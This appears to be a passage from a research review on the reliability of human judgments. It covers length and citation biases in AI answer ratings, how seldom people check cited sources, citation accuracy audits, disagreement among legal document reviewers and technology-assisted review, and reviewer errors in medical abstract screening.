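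The controls may also explain why the advantage of length disappeared from the SciArena votes. A longer answer usually says things that the shorter one doesn't, and Hou and colleagues measured this extra content separately, using software that compares the meaning of the two texts. Once they controlled for it, length had no significant effect, and the top of the interval (1.0 point) is well below the 3.5 points implied by Zhao and colleagues' weight. The earlier figure may therefore have reflected the extra content rather than length itself. The new analysis also differs in other ways, such as leaving out ties and allowing the effect of length to vary between pairs of models.

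In ResearchQA, an increase of one standard deviation in length added 21.4 points, by far the largest effect in any of these analyses. The estimate is imprecise because it comes from only 169 comparisons, but the lower end of its interval is still far above the upper end of SciArena's. The small sample therefore can't fully explain the difference, and neither can expertise, since both groups of raters were trained researchers with access to the cited sources.

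A more likely cause is that every ResearchQA comparison is between the same two models, GPT-4.1-mini and Gemini 2.5 Flash, and the analysis has no term for which model wrote an answer. If one model tends to write answers that are both longer and better, the estimated effect of length will include some of the effect of quality. SciArena has 23 models in 480 different pairings, and Hou and colleagues adjusted for each model's overall strength. They attribute the conflict to differences in the annotators, the vote collection and the answers compared, and leave it for later work.

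In ResearchQA, answers also lost 10.1 points for each standard deviation increase in numbered citations that didn't match the reference list, such as a [7] in the text with no seventh reference. This effect probably reflects how raters check answers, since they can spot such errors without opening any sources.

Hou and colleagues also asked four language models to judge the same pairs without access to the sources. On the SciArena pairs, all four preferred more diverse citations, by 5.2 to 7.5 points, compared with 1.8 for the researchers who voted there. A preference for diverse citations therefore isn't evidence that a rater read the sources. Three of the four models also preferred longer answers, by 9 to 11 points, but the researchers did not.

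### Weak correlations in news summaries

Length seems to have had little effect on raters' choices in an older study, *News Summarization and Evaluation in the Era of GPT-3* (Goyal, Li and Durrett, 2022). Crowd workers chose the best and worst of three summaries of recent news articles, 100 from CNN and 100 from the BBC. GPT-3's summaries won most often and were also the longest, averaging about 68 words for CNN articles, against 58 and 40 for the two older systems. Yet the correlation between length and preference was only 0.17 in one set of articles and 0.02 in the other.

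Search Arena's weight for length, 0.334 per standard deviation, would produce a correlation of about 0.17, close to the one Goyal and colleagues report. For evenly matched answers, a weight of γ per standard deviation corresponds to a correlation with individual votes of roughly γ/2. The conversion is only approximate because Goyal and colleagues may have combined votes before calculating their correlation. Still, an effect that looks negligible as a correlation can look substantial when measured as a change in a ranking.

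Averaging helps to explain why Liu and colleagues found much higher correlations, above 0.8, between length and systems' average scores. A slight preference that barely shows in single votes can dominate the averages developers use to rank systems.

The correlation of 0.02 still suggests that length sometimes doesn't affect raters' choices. The BBC summaries were all one sentence long, with average lengths between 20 and 28 words, so raters didn't need a shortcut to judge them.

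### Whether the effects grow with reading load

If raters go by appearance because they haven't read the source, appearance should matter more when the source is longer. The earlier illustration of a hurried rater is based on this assumption, but none of these studies tests it directly, because none varies the length of the source.

Search Arena comes closest to testing the hypothesis that voters rely more on appearance when there is more to check. The weight for length was 0.156 on factual lookups, less than half the 0.334 for all questions. Answers to factual lookups averaged 168 words, compared with 393 for analysis questions, and contained fewer citations. The weight for citation count was largest on analysis questions. Both results fit that hypothesis.

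Sensible voting would also produce this pattern. Someone who asks for an analysis of nuclear energy may well want more arguments and sources than someone who asks for the date of an election. The comparison varies the kind of question along with the amount of reading, and the length figures measure only the answers, not the web pages the answers draw on.

Comparing whole studies doesn't help either. The table shows how many percentage points each weight for length would add to a 50% chance of winning. Hou and colleagues' figures are averages over all their comparisons, so they are only roughly comparable to the others.

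| Votes | Who voted | Sources | Effect of length |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chatbot Arena (LMSYS) | Public | Usually none | +6.2 |
| Search Arena, factual lookups | Public | Web pages | +3.9 |
| Search Arena, all questions | Public | Web pages | +8.3 |
| SciArena (Zhao and colleagues) | Researchers | Research papers | +3.5 |
| SciArena (Hou and colleagues) | Researchers | Research papers | −1.2 |
| ResearchQA (Hou and colleagues) | PhD-level annotators | Research papers | +21.4 |

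The research papers require the most reading, and they have both the smallest and the largest length effects. Differences in raters, models and controls outweigh any effect of reading load. The link between reading load and length bias is therefore inferred from how little time raters have, not from these votes.

Existing Search Arena votes could provide a better test, because the records include the addresses of the pages each system retrieved, and a researcher could use these to measure how long the cited pages were. The researcher could then add a term to the formula, the difference in answer length multiplied by the length of the sources, to see whether answer length affects raters' choices more when the sources are longer. The comparison would have to stay within one kind of question. Hou and colleagues similarly tested whether the effect of citation diversity depends on answer length,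 and found no sign that it does in the human votes.

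## Observations of how often people check citations

Search Arena's votes are only indirect evidence of whether voters opened the cited pages. Clicks and cursor movements are more direct.

### The steps of a check

To verify a citation, a reader opens the source, finds the relevant passage, and decides how much of the claim it supports. Liu, Zhang and Liang (2023), in *Evaluating Verifiability in Generative Search Engines*, used three verdicts. A citation gives full support if the source backs the whole claim, partial support if it backs only part of it, and no support if it backs none of it.

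In one example, an AI answer stated that the James Webb Space Telescope had captured the first direct image of an exoplanet and had also photographed the Pillars of Creation in the Eagle Nebula. The first citation led to a NASA page headed "NASA's Webb Confirms Its First Exoplanet". This citation gave the sentence no support, because confirming that a planet exists is different from photographing it, but a reader who saw only the headline could easily have accepted it. The second citation led to a CNN page about the Pillars of Creation, which supported only that half of the sentence.

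Google researchers developed a stricter procedure. Rashkin, Nikolaev and colleagues (2021), in *Measuring Attribution in Natural Language Generation Models*, call a statement "attributable to identified sources" if an ordinary reader would still accept it with "according to this source" in front. Their raters work through these steps:

1. The rater reads the answer and any earlier conversation, but not the source, and decides whether all of it is understandable. "He was 25 years old" passes only if the conversation makes clear who he was and when.
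2. The rater works out the full meaning, such as "George Harrison was 25 when his album *Wonderwall Music* was released".
3. The source appears, and the rater tries putting "according to this source" in front of the full statement. A passage with Harrison's birth date (February 1943) and the album's release date (November 1968) passes, even though it never gives his age.
4. The rater answers yes only if the source supports every part. Partial support counts as a no.

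The source stays hidden in the first step because raters who can see it may use it to fill gaps in an unclear answer.

Nine full-time annotators in Hyderabad, India, first practiced on pilot tasks that required them to justify each verdict in writing. Five of them judged each item. Their agreement with one another (alpha) was 0.69 for news summaries and 0.76 to 0.79 for conversational answers, far above the 0.25 for preferences in PreferRead. They agreed less with two of the paper's authors (0.54 to 0.61 on the samples both groups judged), mostly because the annotators were more lenient when the wording was ambiguous.

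With practice, the annotators needed an average of 73 seconds for a conversational answer and 264 seconds for a news summary. They already had the right passage or article on screen, so ordinary readers would need longer. *Synthetic Sources?* (2026) reports that when four AI search engines gave answers with citations, those answers contained nine citations on average. At 73 seconds each, checking all nine would take about 11 minutes.

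### Clicks and hovers

*Analyzing the Presentation, Content, and Utilization of References* (Ouyang and Narechania, 2026) recorded how 12 undergraduates used nine AI chat systems, including ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini. The students worked through set questions, such as why leaves change color in the fall and whether renewable energy or carbon capture is more effective against climate change. They had to study each answer and judge its accuracy, but nobody told them to look at the references.

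The rates at which students hovered over or clicked references stayed below 25% on every system. ChatGPT had the highest rates, at about 22% for hovering and 12% for clicking. Satisfaction was mostly above 4 out of 5, and students often agreed with an answer without viewing its references, even on systems whose references the researchers had scored as less accurate.

It is unclear from the paper what these percentages are shares of. If they are shares of references, 12% would mean a reasonable spot check of about one click per ChatGPT answer, since ChatGPT gave an average of 9.5 references per answer. If they are shares of answers, students opened no source for the other 88%. With 12 students, the differences between systems are also uncertain.

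*Investigating Click Behaviors On Google Search Result Pages* (Chapekis, Lieb and colleagues, 2026) analyzes a much larger record of everyday behavior from the Pew Research Center, covering the browsing of 900 US adults in March 2025. About 18% of their Google searches produced an AI Overview, a summary above the search results. People clicked a source cited in the Overview on about 1% of visits to these pages. They clicked an ordinary search result on 8% of visits with an Overview and 15% without one.

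The 1% may be too low. It includes only the first page people opened after the search and only the first three sources in each Overview, and the researchers collected the Overviews in April, by which time some may have changed. People could also have checked a claim through an ordinary search result, but even if every such click was a check, the total would be only 9%. Many of those clicks would have missed the cited source. *User First Intelligence* (2026) cites an audit of 55,393 searches in which nearly 30% of the websites that Overviews cited did not appear on the first page of results.

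### Whether citations make people trust an answer

People may skip the check because the citation itself reassures them. Ding, Facciani and colleagues tested this on 303 people from Prolific in March 2024 (*Citations and Trust in LLM Generated Answers*, 2025). Each participant asked ten questions of their own and rated their trust in ChatGPT's answers, which were at most three sentences long, from 1 to 10. The researchers randomly assigned participants to see zero, one or five citations. Some of those who saw citations got links from a web search on the answer, while others got links from earlier participants' questions.

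People trusted answers more when they had citations, but five citations raised trust no more than one did. Ding and colleagues report that even random citations raised trust, though less than relevant ones did.

Participants checked citations on 193 of 1,976 answers, or 9.8%. Checking meant hovering over a citation number to reveal a web address, so some participants may never have opened the source. They trusted the answers they checked less than the ones they didn't. Doubts about an answer could have prompted the check, since participants chose which citations to check, though Ding and colleagues describe the difference as a decrease in trust. When participants checked random citations, their trust averaged 7.55, about the same as the 7.73 for answers with no citations. Seeing an unrelated address may have removed the benefit of having a citation, or these participants may have been skeptical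 from the start.

In a larger experiment, reported in *When Should I Trust This?*, Warren, Eser and colleagues (2026) showed 5,151 US adults a screenshot of a chatbot's answer about plant care, physics or a drug dose. In one condition, icons below the answer indicated its sources. Participants didn't trust these answers significantly more than answers with nothing added. However, they couldn't open the sources, and each person saw only one answer, so citations could matter more in normal use.

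In the same experiment, people could barely tell correct answers from incorrect ones by reading the answers alone. Before learning whether the chatbot was right, they rated correct answers 3.78 out of 5 for accuracy and incorrect ones 3.63. One incorrect answer gave a starting dose of labetalol, a blood pressure drug, that was five times too high.

### What people report about their own checking

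People say they verify answers more often than the click data suggest. Warren and colleagues also surveyed 1,000 American chatbot users, and about 95% said they verified answers some of the time. Another 39 said they never did, and 14 said they always did.

These survey answers are compatible with low click rates, because the survey measured how many people check citations, while the click studies measured how often they do. In Ding and colleagues' experiment, 42% of the participants who saw citations checked at least one, but together they checked fewer than 10% of the answers. People also verify answers in other ways, and the most common one in the survey was looking up more information online.

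Peer reviewers, who judge research papers before publication, have a stronger duty to check citations. For *GHOSTCITE*, Xu, Qiu and colleagues (2026) surveyed 94 researchers, 30 of whom answered questions about their work as reviewers. Of those 30, 23 (76.7%) said they did not thoroughly check references, and 24 said they had never suspected a submission of containing a fake one. Because the sample is small, the 95% confidence interval for the 76.7% figure is wide, from about 59% to 88%. Xu and colleagues warn that people tend to exaggerate their diligence in surveys, so the true share of reviewers who don't check thoroughly could be higher.

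Fang, Xu and colleagues (2026) interviewed 12 reviewers from artificial intelligence and human–computer interaction for *Rethinking Inline Citation Verification in Scholarly Communication*. The reviewers said they were selective about which citations they verified. They concentrated on those that a paper's argument depended on, such as earlier work that the authors claimed to improve on, and skipped background material that sounded reasonable. One thought that perhaps three to five of a paper's hundred citations mattered. Another thought checking was mainly the authors' job, and a third opened cited papers mostly to learn something.

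Fang and colleagues then surveyed 203 researchers with reviewing experience. The most common difficulty in checking citations was lack of time, which 88% named. In addition, 40% had trouble getting access to cited papers, 63% had trouble finding the exact statement, and 43% lacked knowledge of the subject. Only about 3.5% of invited researchers completed the survey, so the respondents may care about citations more than most reviewers do.

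Clearer instructions might lead reviewers to check citations more often. Of the 188 respondents who consulted reviewing guidelines, about half said the guidelines didn't mention verifying citations. Those who were more familiar with the guidelines reported checking more, but this may be because conscientious reviewers are more likely both to read guidelines and to check citations.

### How often citations fail

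Liu, Zhang and Liang's audit is now mostly of historical interest. In early 2023, they sent 1,450 queries to each of four AI search engines and had 34 people judge the answers. On average, 74.5% of citations supported their sentences, but only 51.5% of sentences were fully supported, partly because sentences without citations counted as unsupported.

Liu, Zhang and Liang found that, among four systems, those whose answers seemed more helpful tended to have less accurate citations (a correlation of −0.96). They suspect that some systems copied closely from web pages, which made the citations accurate but filled the answers with irrelevant material. The pattern may not hold beyond these four systems, but it shows that a helpfulness rating can't replace checking the citations.

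Among later audits of AI answers, *Measuring Google AI Overviews* (2026) compares claims in Google's summaries with the full text of the pages they cite, and *DeepTRACE* (2025) tests AI search engines and systems that write longer research reports. *OpenBioRQ* (2026) tests three models on unsolved biomedical research questions. For a human comparison, *Systematic review and meta-analysis of quotation inaccuracy in medicine* (Baethge and Jergas, 2025) combines 46 studies of how accurately medical authors report the content of their references.

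| Audit | Text | Share that held up |
|---|---|---|
| Liu, Zhang and Liang | AI search answers | 74.5% of citations |
| *DeepTRACE* | AI search answers and research reports | 40–80% of citations, depending on the system |
| *Measuring Google AI Overviews* | Google's search summaries | 89.0% of claims |
| *OpenBioRQ* | Biomedical research answers | 37.4% of citations fully, 46.7% partly |
| Baethge and Jergas | Medical publications by people | 83.1% of quotations |

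The rates are not directly comparable, because each audit defines success differently. In *OpenBioRQ*, about 37% of the citations would pass under Rashkin and colleagues' yes-or-no rule, but 84% would pass if partial support counted. The judges in that audit were language models, and they also disagreed with each other. One labeled 15.9% of the citations as pointing to the wrong paper, and another labeled 10.6% that way.

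The range is just as wide for research reports. *Detecting and Correcting Reference Hallucinations in Commercial LLMs and Deep Research Agents* (2026) describes two tests of systems that write them. Citation accuracy ran from 78% to 94% in one test, and the best system in the other scored 65% for citation quality.

Google's Overviews did comparatively well. *Optimizing Visibility in Generative Engines* (2026) reports that, of the 98,020 claims audited, 6.98% appeared in none of the cited sources, 2.66% contradicted a source, and 1.39% concerned points on which the sources disagreed. Some of the unsupported claims were probably correct, such as temperatures and forecasts that Google seems to have taken from live weather data instead of the cited pages.

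A review by Jergas and Baethge found that medical authors misreported their sources in 16.9% of quotations. About half of these errors were major, meaning that the source did not support the claim at all. A typical minor error was a reference to "42 patients" when the source described 42 abscesses in 40 patients. *Quotation accuracy in medical journal articles*, their earlier review from 2015, put the total at 25.4%. The newer review adjusts for references that authors quote more than once, and the same adjustment lowers the figure for the older studies to 17.0%, so authors have not become more careful since.

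### When skipping a check makes sense

Whether a check is worth making depends partly on how long it takes to find an error that way. If each check takes *t* minutes, a share *q* of citations fail, and a check exposes a failure with probability *d*, then

$$\text{average time per error found} = \frac{t}{q \times d}$$

If every check takes 73 seconds and exposes any failure, a reader facing the Overviews' failure rate of 11.03% would find an unsupported claim after 11 minutes of checking, on average. Finding a claim that contradicts its source would take 46 minutes. A reader looking up a drug dose should do this work, but it is reasonable to skip it when asking how often to water a houseplant. In Warren and colleagues' survey, 39% of users said that important or high-stakes subjects prompted them to double-check.

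It makes even less sense for reviewers to search by hand for references that don't exist. Xu and colleagues examined 2.2 million citations in 56,381 published computer science papers and confirmed 739 as invalid, or about one in 3,000. At 73 seconds per citation, finding one invalid citation would take a reviewer about 60 hours. Submissions that haven't passed review may contain more. But software can do most of the checking, and 70% of the survey's respondents strongly supported automatic checks. A low rate of invalid references in one setting doesn't imply a low rate in another. When Xu and colleagues asked 13 language models to list references on given topics, the models invented between 14% and 95% of them.

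An average government report takes 32 minutes to read. If each check meant reading one, finding one unsupported claim at the same failure rate would take almost five hours. Links to the exact passage could shorten the search, but most of the unsupported claims in Google's Overviews had no such passage to link to.

Users can reasonably rely on most citations being sound, because they have to do the checking and they bear most of the consequences of a mistake. An unsupported claim may also be true, and users usually care about truth. Raters who do the same fail at their job, which is to find the unsupported claims. If citations support 89% of claims, a rater who accepts every claim will be right 89% of the time but catch none of the errors.

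None of the participants in these click studies were professional raters. Ouyang and Narechania's students had the task most similar to a rater's, since they had to judge accuracy, but they weren't choosing between answers for a developer.

Whether a rater who skips the checks is negligent depends on what the developer asked and paid for. At 73 seconds a citation, comparing two answers with nine citations each would take about 22 minutes, but Hosking and colleagues' crowd workers typically spent less than three minutes comparing a pair. Raters with that little time can't check everything, and the developer is mainly at fault for treating their votes as evidence of faithfulness. Rashkin and colleagues' annotators had full-time jobs and had to give a verdict on each source, so one who skipped the source would be failing to do the work, even if most of the statements turned out to be supported.

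## Second reviews of legal documents

Some lawyers, much like Rashkin and colleagues' annotators, judge one document after another. In US civil litigation, each side can require the other to hand over documents that bear on the case, a process called discovery. Teams of reviewers, often junior lawyers, mark whether each document is relevant to the request. They also mark privileged documents, which the client may legally withhold, such as confidential exchanges with its lawyers. Researchers have sometimes tested how reliable these judgments were by having new reviewers repeat part of the work without seeing the first verdicts.

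The collections can be enormous. *Document Categorization in Legal Electronic Discovery* (Roitblat, Kershaw and Oot, 2010) describes a US Justice Department request for documents about Verizon's acquisition of MCI, another telephone company. Reviewing the 1.6 million items took 225 attorneys about four months and cost $13.6 million, or $8.50 an item. In a separate research exercise in 2008, volunteer reviewers, mostly law students, averaged 21.5 documents an hour. At that pace, one person working 2,000 hours a year would need 37 years to review the Verizon collection.

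### How often reviewers choose the same documents

Recall is the share of the relevant documents that a reviewer marks as relevant. Precision is the share of the marked documents that are relevant. If a collection has 100 relevant emails and a reviewer marks 80 emails, 60 of which are relevant, recall is 60% and precision is 75%.

Overlap compares two reviewers without assuming that either is right. It is the number of documents both marked as relevant, divided by the number that at least one of them marked. If a second reviewer marks exactly the 100 relevant emails, both reviewers have marked 60 of the 120 emails that at least one of them marked, an overlap of 50%. They still agree on 94% of the whole collection, because both consider most of the emails irrelevant.

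Later legal studies often start from a comparison that Ellen Voorhees of the US National Institute of Standards and Technology published in 2000. According to the summary in Grossman and Cormack's *Technology-Assisted Review in E-Discovery Can Be More Effective and More Efficient* (2011), three professional assessors judged documents for each of 49 search topics, 13,435 in all, and the overlap between any two assessors was 42% to 49%. Voorhees concluded that 65% recall at 65% precision was a practical upper limit for search systems, since people agreed no better than that. The limit holds only if the disagreements reflect real uncertainty about relevance. If they come from individual mistakes, a system could do better than any one assessor.

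These disagreements barely affected the ranking of search systems. In *Do detailed instructions improve assessor agreement?*, Webber (2012) reports a correlation of 0.94 between rankings based on different assessors' judgments. He also warns that assessors who just look for keywords could favor systems that do the same.

In the Verizon case, two teams of five experienced reviewers re-marked a random sample of 5,000 documents about two years after the original review. Grossman and Cormack calculated the overlaps below from the published counts.

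| Comparison | Agreement on all documents | Overlap |
|---|---|---|
| Original review and Team A | 75.6% | 16.3% |
| Original review and Team B | 72.0% | 15.8% |
| Team A and Team B | 70.3% | 28.1% |

The new teams applied a broader standard of relevance, but many of their disagreements with the original attorneys must have had another cause. The original attorneys marked 488 of the 5,000 documents as relevant, while Team A marked 1,209. That difference alone limited the overlap to 40%. But Team A marked only 238 of the original 488, and it would have marked nearly all of them if it had differed only in applying a broader standard.

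Oot, a senior litigator at Verizon and one of the paper's authors, then settled the 1,487 cases where the two teams disagreed. Team A had 77% recall and 61% precision against the resulting list, but 49% recall and 20% precision against the original review. The original review did worse than Team A against Oot's list, with 23% recall and 44% precision, calculated from the published counts. Neither standard is very reliable. Oot's list treats every verdict the two teams shared as correct, which raises both teams' scores, and few of the original attorneys knew much about the business issues in the case.

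Roitblat and colleagues also had two commercial systems sort the collection. Both agreed with the original review on about 83% of documents, more than either team did. This is weak evidence for the systems, because marking nothing as relevant would have produced about 90% agreement. The systems also did better than the teams on measures that correct for chance, which is stronger evidence. However, one system used the new teams' settled verdicts to classify the documents, so its results weren't independent of theirs.

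### Lawyers against ranking software

In technology-assisted review, people read only part of a collection, and software uses their verdicts to find or sort the rest. Cormack and Grossman (2017), in *Navigating Imprecision in Relevance Assessments on the Road to Total Recall*, describe one version:

1. The reviewer starts with a search query.
2. Software ranks the documents by how likely they are to be relevant, and the reviewer marks those at the top.
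3. The software learns from these marks and ranks the remaining documents again.
4. The process continues until new batches contain few relevant documents.

Grossman and Cormack's comparison with full manual review, the best known, uses a 2009 research exercise on 836,165 emails and attachments from Enron, the energy company that collapsed in 2001. Lawyers wrote a mock complaint and requests for documents. The search firm H5 and a University of Waterloo team handled five of the requests with software, reading an average of 1.9% of the collection for each. Law students or professional reviewers marked a separate sample of about 7,000 documents per request, which Grossman and Cormack used to estimate the results of a full manual review.

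| Subject of request | Manual reviewers | Manual recall | Manual precision | Assisted recall | Assisted precision |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prepay transactions | Students | 75.6% | 5.0% | 77.8% | 91.2% |
| An accounting rule | Students | 79.9% | 26.7% | 67.3% | 88.4% |
| Financial forecasts | Professionals | 25.2% | 12.5% | 86.5% | 69.2% |
| Document destruction | Professionals | 36.9% | 25.5% | 76.2% | 84.4% |
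| Football and gambling | Professionals | 79.0% | 89.0% | 76.1% | 90.7% |
| Average | | 59.3% | 31.7% | 76.7% | 84.7% |

The difference in average precision is far too large to be due to chance, but the difference in average recall is not statistically significant. Precision also tends to be low when relevant documents are rare. For the first request, the published figures imply about 2,500 relevant documents and more than 830,000 irrelevant ones. The students would have wrongly marked only about 4% of the irrelevant documents, but those mistakes would have outnumbered their correct marks by 19 to 1.

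Critics objected that the assisted teams could appeal any of the manual reviewers' verdicts to a senior lawyer, who did not review them blind, and that the manual verdicts became the answer key wherever nobody appealed. They also argued that the manual reviewers were poorly trained or supervised, and that the assisted teams had put in extraordinary effort. Grossman and Cormack chose the two teams out of eleven that they knew had done best, though they corrected their statistics for this. Cormack had worked on the Waterloo entry, and Grossman was the senior lawyer who ruled on appeals about document destruction. But the comparison also favored the manual reviewers in two ways, because they had more detailed guidance than the assisted teams and any of their mistakes that nobody appealed counted as correct.

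A later test removed some of these problems by comparing one expert with himself. Roger Christman, a senior archivist for the state of Virginia, had reviewed 401,960 emails from Governor Tim Kaine's administration for his job. More than two years later, he reviewed a sample of 2,798 again without seeing his earlier verdicts, and after another two months he settled the 901 cases where the two verdicts differed. Cormack and Grossman used his verdicts to simulate an assisted review. Averaged over three sorting tasks, his original review had 95% recall and 83% precision, while the assisted one had 93% and 88% with 44% of the reading. The reduction in reading was much smaller when a large share of the emails was relevant. He would still have had to read 87% of the emails to pick out those worth archiving.

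The software's main advantage over a careful expert, then, was that it required less reading. Its much larger lead in the Enron exercise may be due as much to poor manual review as to the software itself.

### Careless reading or unclear criteria

Lawyers disagree about whether low overlap between two reviews comes from careless reviewers or unclear criteria. Closer supervision should reduce carelessness, and a careful review can be called better than a careless one. But when the criteria are unclear, two competent reviewers can reach opposite verdicts without either being wrong.

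Grossman and Cormack first examined 211 relevant emails that professional reviewers had missed in the requests about document destruction and football. They judged 65% of the misses to be plain errors, 31% misreadings of the guidelines and only 4% debatable. The misses they classed as plain errors included an email asking a colleague for $80 in fantasy football dues and another whose writer said he would be "shredding" until 11 a.m. "Shredding" is also slang for snowboarding, so the second email may not have been about destroying documents.

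Grossman and Cormack extended the analysis in *Inconsistent Responsiveness Determination in Document Review* (2012). The senior lawyers had overturned 2,652 verdicts, 89% of those that teams appealed. In samples of these, Grossman and Cormack found the senior lawyer clearly right in nearly 90% of cases, clearly wrong in about 5%, and open to argument in about 5%. They had expected most of the documents to be borderline.

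To show that people can disagree even when a question has a right answer, they also gave eleven volunteers, mostly well-known lawyers and judges, a page of 25 letter T's and asked them to pick out the ones that were taller than they were wide, without using a ruler. Height and width differed by more than 5% in every letter, yet the volunteers' accuracy ranged from 48% to 96%.

The study of overturned verdicts probably exaggerates the role of carelessness, because a team is more likely to appeal, and to win, when the mistake is obvious. The senior lawyers weren't entirely consistent either. When Grossman reconsidered ten of her most doubtful rulings without seeing her earlier decisions, she repeated five, reversed three and called two debatable.

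Webber tested whether vague instructions were the main cause of disagreement. Two high school interns judged some emails using only a one-sentence request and others using five pages of guidelines with examples. Their chance-corrected agreement (kappa) was 0.52 with the short request and 0.53 with the guidelines. The experiment was large enough to detect a big improvement but could have missed a modest one, and it covered only one request.

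The interns then reviewed some of the documents again together. Their agreement with each other rose to at least 0.95, but their agreement with the official answers was only about 0.67 to 0.69. One intern had already reached 0.71 working alone, so the discussion did not make both of them more accurate.

*Factors Affecting the Performance of Reviewers in a Large-Scale Technology-Assisted Review Project* (Harbison, Grossman and colleagues, 2024) describes similar trouble among more experienced reviewers in an Irish lawsuit over a failed insurance company. The reviewers were barristers who had worked on large reviews before. They worked in pairs, and each also reviewed 10% of the other's documents as a check. Agreement within pairs ranged from 56% to 97%, depending on the category of document. For one category, one pair agreed on 89% of documents and a later pair on 56%, so the wording of the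 criteria can't have been the only cause of disagreement.

Some barristers gradually changed the criteria they applied. In a group of four, one marked 97% of a batch as relevant while two colleagues were marking 15% and 3% of theirs. Harbison and colleagues found that reviewers sometimes lost track of the criterion or came to associate certain words with relevance, usually wrongly, even though the correct definition was in their briefing notes. Solicitors who knew the case well checked some of the work, but they disagreed with the barristers about as often as the barristers disagreed with each other.

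Christman reviewed the Kaine emails twice, so differences between people can't explain why his two sets of judgments differed. The overlap between his first and second reviews was 81% for emails that the state had to preserve because of the Virginia Tech shooting, 60% for archival records and 64% for restricted ones. He settled his own disagreements in a final round that he called challenging, which suggests that many of them were hard cases rather than slips. Carelessness, hard cases and drifting standards probably all contribute to such disagreements. Which of these looks most important depends partly on how researchers choose the disagreements they study, since successful appeals turn up plain mistakes and a careful expert's second thoughts turn up hard cases.

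### Estimating what nobody has read

People are poor judges of how much they have missed. In a 1985 study by David Blair and M. E. Maron, searchers looked in a collection of about 40,000 documents for those about a train that had failed to stop at the end of its line. They thought they had found at least 75% of the relevant documents, but had found about 20%. One side in the case called the event "the unfortunate incident", the other called it an accident or a disaster, and some documents referred only to a "situation" or a "problem".

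Reviewers now often take a random sample of the unread documents to estimate how many relevant ones remain, which lawyers call an elusion test. If reviewers have found *R* relevant documents, *U* documents remain unread, and *m* of a sample of *n* unread documents turn out to be relevant, then

$$\text{estimated recall} = \frac{R}{R + U \times m/n}$$

Suppose reviewers have found 9,000 relevant documents and 500,000 remain unread. If 3 of a sample of 1,500 unread documents are relevant, about 1,000 relevant documents remain and recall is about 90%. The 95% confidence interval is wide, from about 75% to 98%, because the estimate depends on only three documents. The estimate also assumes that the sample's reviewers make no mistakes. Overlooking relevant documents in the sample raises the estimate. If they missed two of the three, it would be 96%.

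Harbison and colleagues saw signs of this problem in practice. Reviewers have an incentive to be strict about what counts as relevant in an elusion test, since every relevant document they find lowers the recall their side can report. In one vaguely defined category, two tests put recall at 98% and 100%, because reviewers could justify rejecting almost anything in the sample. In another, the original reviewers' test gave 89%, while a test by a different pair of reviewers gave 15%.

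When reviewers mark irrelevant documents as relevant, they can instead make recall look too low. In the Enron exercise, the senior lawyers' corrections to the answer key raised the estimated recall of the best entries for four of the requests from under 20% to about 80%. Cormack and Grossman explain that when reviewers judge a sample representing hundreds of thousands of irrelevant documents, even a small error rate adds thousands of supposedly relevant documents to the estimated total, which no good search would find.

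Reading every document a second time would catch some of these mistakes but would be very expensive. Cormack and Grossman instead send a second reviewer only the documents on which the first reviewer and the software disagree. In a simulation using the judgments from Voorhees's study, this method raised average recall from 57% to 64% and precision from 69% to 82%, compared with one assessor reading the whole collection, and required about 4% as much reading.

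Courts don't require a perfect search. In a 2012 opinion included in Grossman and Cormack's *Selected Court Citations*, US magistrate judge Andrew Peck wrote that a review method should have higher recall and precision than another method, at a cost proportionate to the value of the case.

### From relevance marks to faithfulness judgments

The software in these comparisons only sorted documents, and none of the lawyers rated an AI system's answers. Their disagreements are still relevant to such ratings. Some of the emails they missed were only a line or two long, which is more evidence that a heavy reading load isn't the only cause of unreliable judgments.

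Relevance also depends on what a particular lawyer wants, so someone has to make the final decision. In this respect, relevance is more like coverage than faithfulness, because disagreements about faithfulness are more likely to come from a mistake.

Reviewers mark relevance one document at a time, but a rater may need several documents to judge whether a summary is faithful. Suppose a rater can refute a claim only by combining three emails, and a search has an independent 80% chance of finding each one. The search will find all three only about 51% of the time. A review with good recall for single documents can therefore be a poor basis for judging a summary of the whole collection.

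Developers could still use the elusion test to estimate how many errors their raters miss. Suppose raters correctly flag 300 false claims and accept 9,000 others. A second group with more time checks a random sample of 300 accepted claims and finds that 10 are false. At that rate, the 9,000 accepted claims would contain about 300 errors, so the raters would have caught about 50% of all errors, with a 95% interval of roughly 36% to 67%. The second group would have to read far more per item than a legal reviewer does. Reading the sources for 300 claims would take 160 hours if each claim came from a different government report of average length.

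## Error-detection studies with medical records and research papers

Medical researchers can sometimes compare verdicts with a correct answer, which lawyers can rarely do, because the researchers can plant errors in a text or read a paper in full after someone has judged it from its abstract.

### Screening abstracts

A systematic review tries to find every study on a question, such as whether a drug prevents strokes, and combine the results. Reviewers search databases for possible studies, screen the abstracts, read the promising papers in full, and copy the data they need into a table. *Error rates of human reviewers during abstract screening in systematic reviews* (Wang, Nayfeh and colleagues, 2020) cites estimates that one person spends 0.9 minutes on each abstract, 7 minutes on each full paper and 53 minutes extracting the data from it.

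Someone screening an abstract judges a paper without most of its text, and the later full reading shows whether the judgment was right. Wang and colleagues used this to measure errors in 25 reviews that one US center conducted between 2010 and 2017. Two people had independently screened each of 139,467 abstracts, and a paper went on to a full reading if either chose it. Wang and colleagues counted a decision as an error if it conflicted with the final list of studies.

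By this measure, 10.76% of decisions were errors, and averages ranged from 6% to 21% across medical fields. But only 5.48% of the papers made the final lists, so someone who rejected every abstract unread would have had an error rate of about 5.5%, half that of the real reviewers. A single error rate is misleading here because it counts both kinds of mistake equally. Rejecting a relevant paper can remove it from the review for good, which is much worse than spending a few minutes reading an irrelevant one.

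Most of the errors were wrong inclusions, which are less serious than wrong rejections because reading the full paper reveals them. At least one of the two reviewers had accepted each study on a final list at the abstract stage, so at most one can have wrongly rejected it. Wrong rejections therefore made up at most about 2.7% of decisions, and wrong inclusions made up at least three-quarters of the errors. Wang and colleagues acknowledge that reviewers may not be to blame when an abstract leaves out necessary details. They also couldn't count relevant papers that both reviewers rejected, because nobody looked at those again.

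### What a second reviewer recovers

Most organizations that set standards for systematic reviews recommend two independent screeners. An early study supporting this, *Identification of randomized controlled trials in systematic reviews* (2002), reports that single reviewers missed an average of 8% of eligible reports, and up to 24%, while pairs missed almost none. Of the records on which two reviewers disagreed, 22% turned out to be eligible.

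Gerald Gartlehner and colleagues compared single reviewers with pairs in a 2020 randomized trial in which 280 volunteers screened 2,000 abstracts online. *Characteristics and recovery methods of studies falsely excluded during literature screening* reports that single reviewers missed 13.4% of the relevant studies and pairs missed 2.5%. If the two reviewers' mistakes had been unrelated, pairs would have missed 1.8% (0.134²). The actual figure is close to that, so most of the misses were probably individual slips, which a second person can catch, rather than effects of a shared bias.

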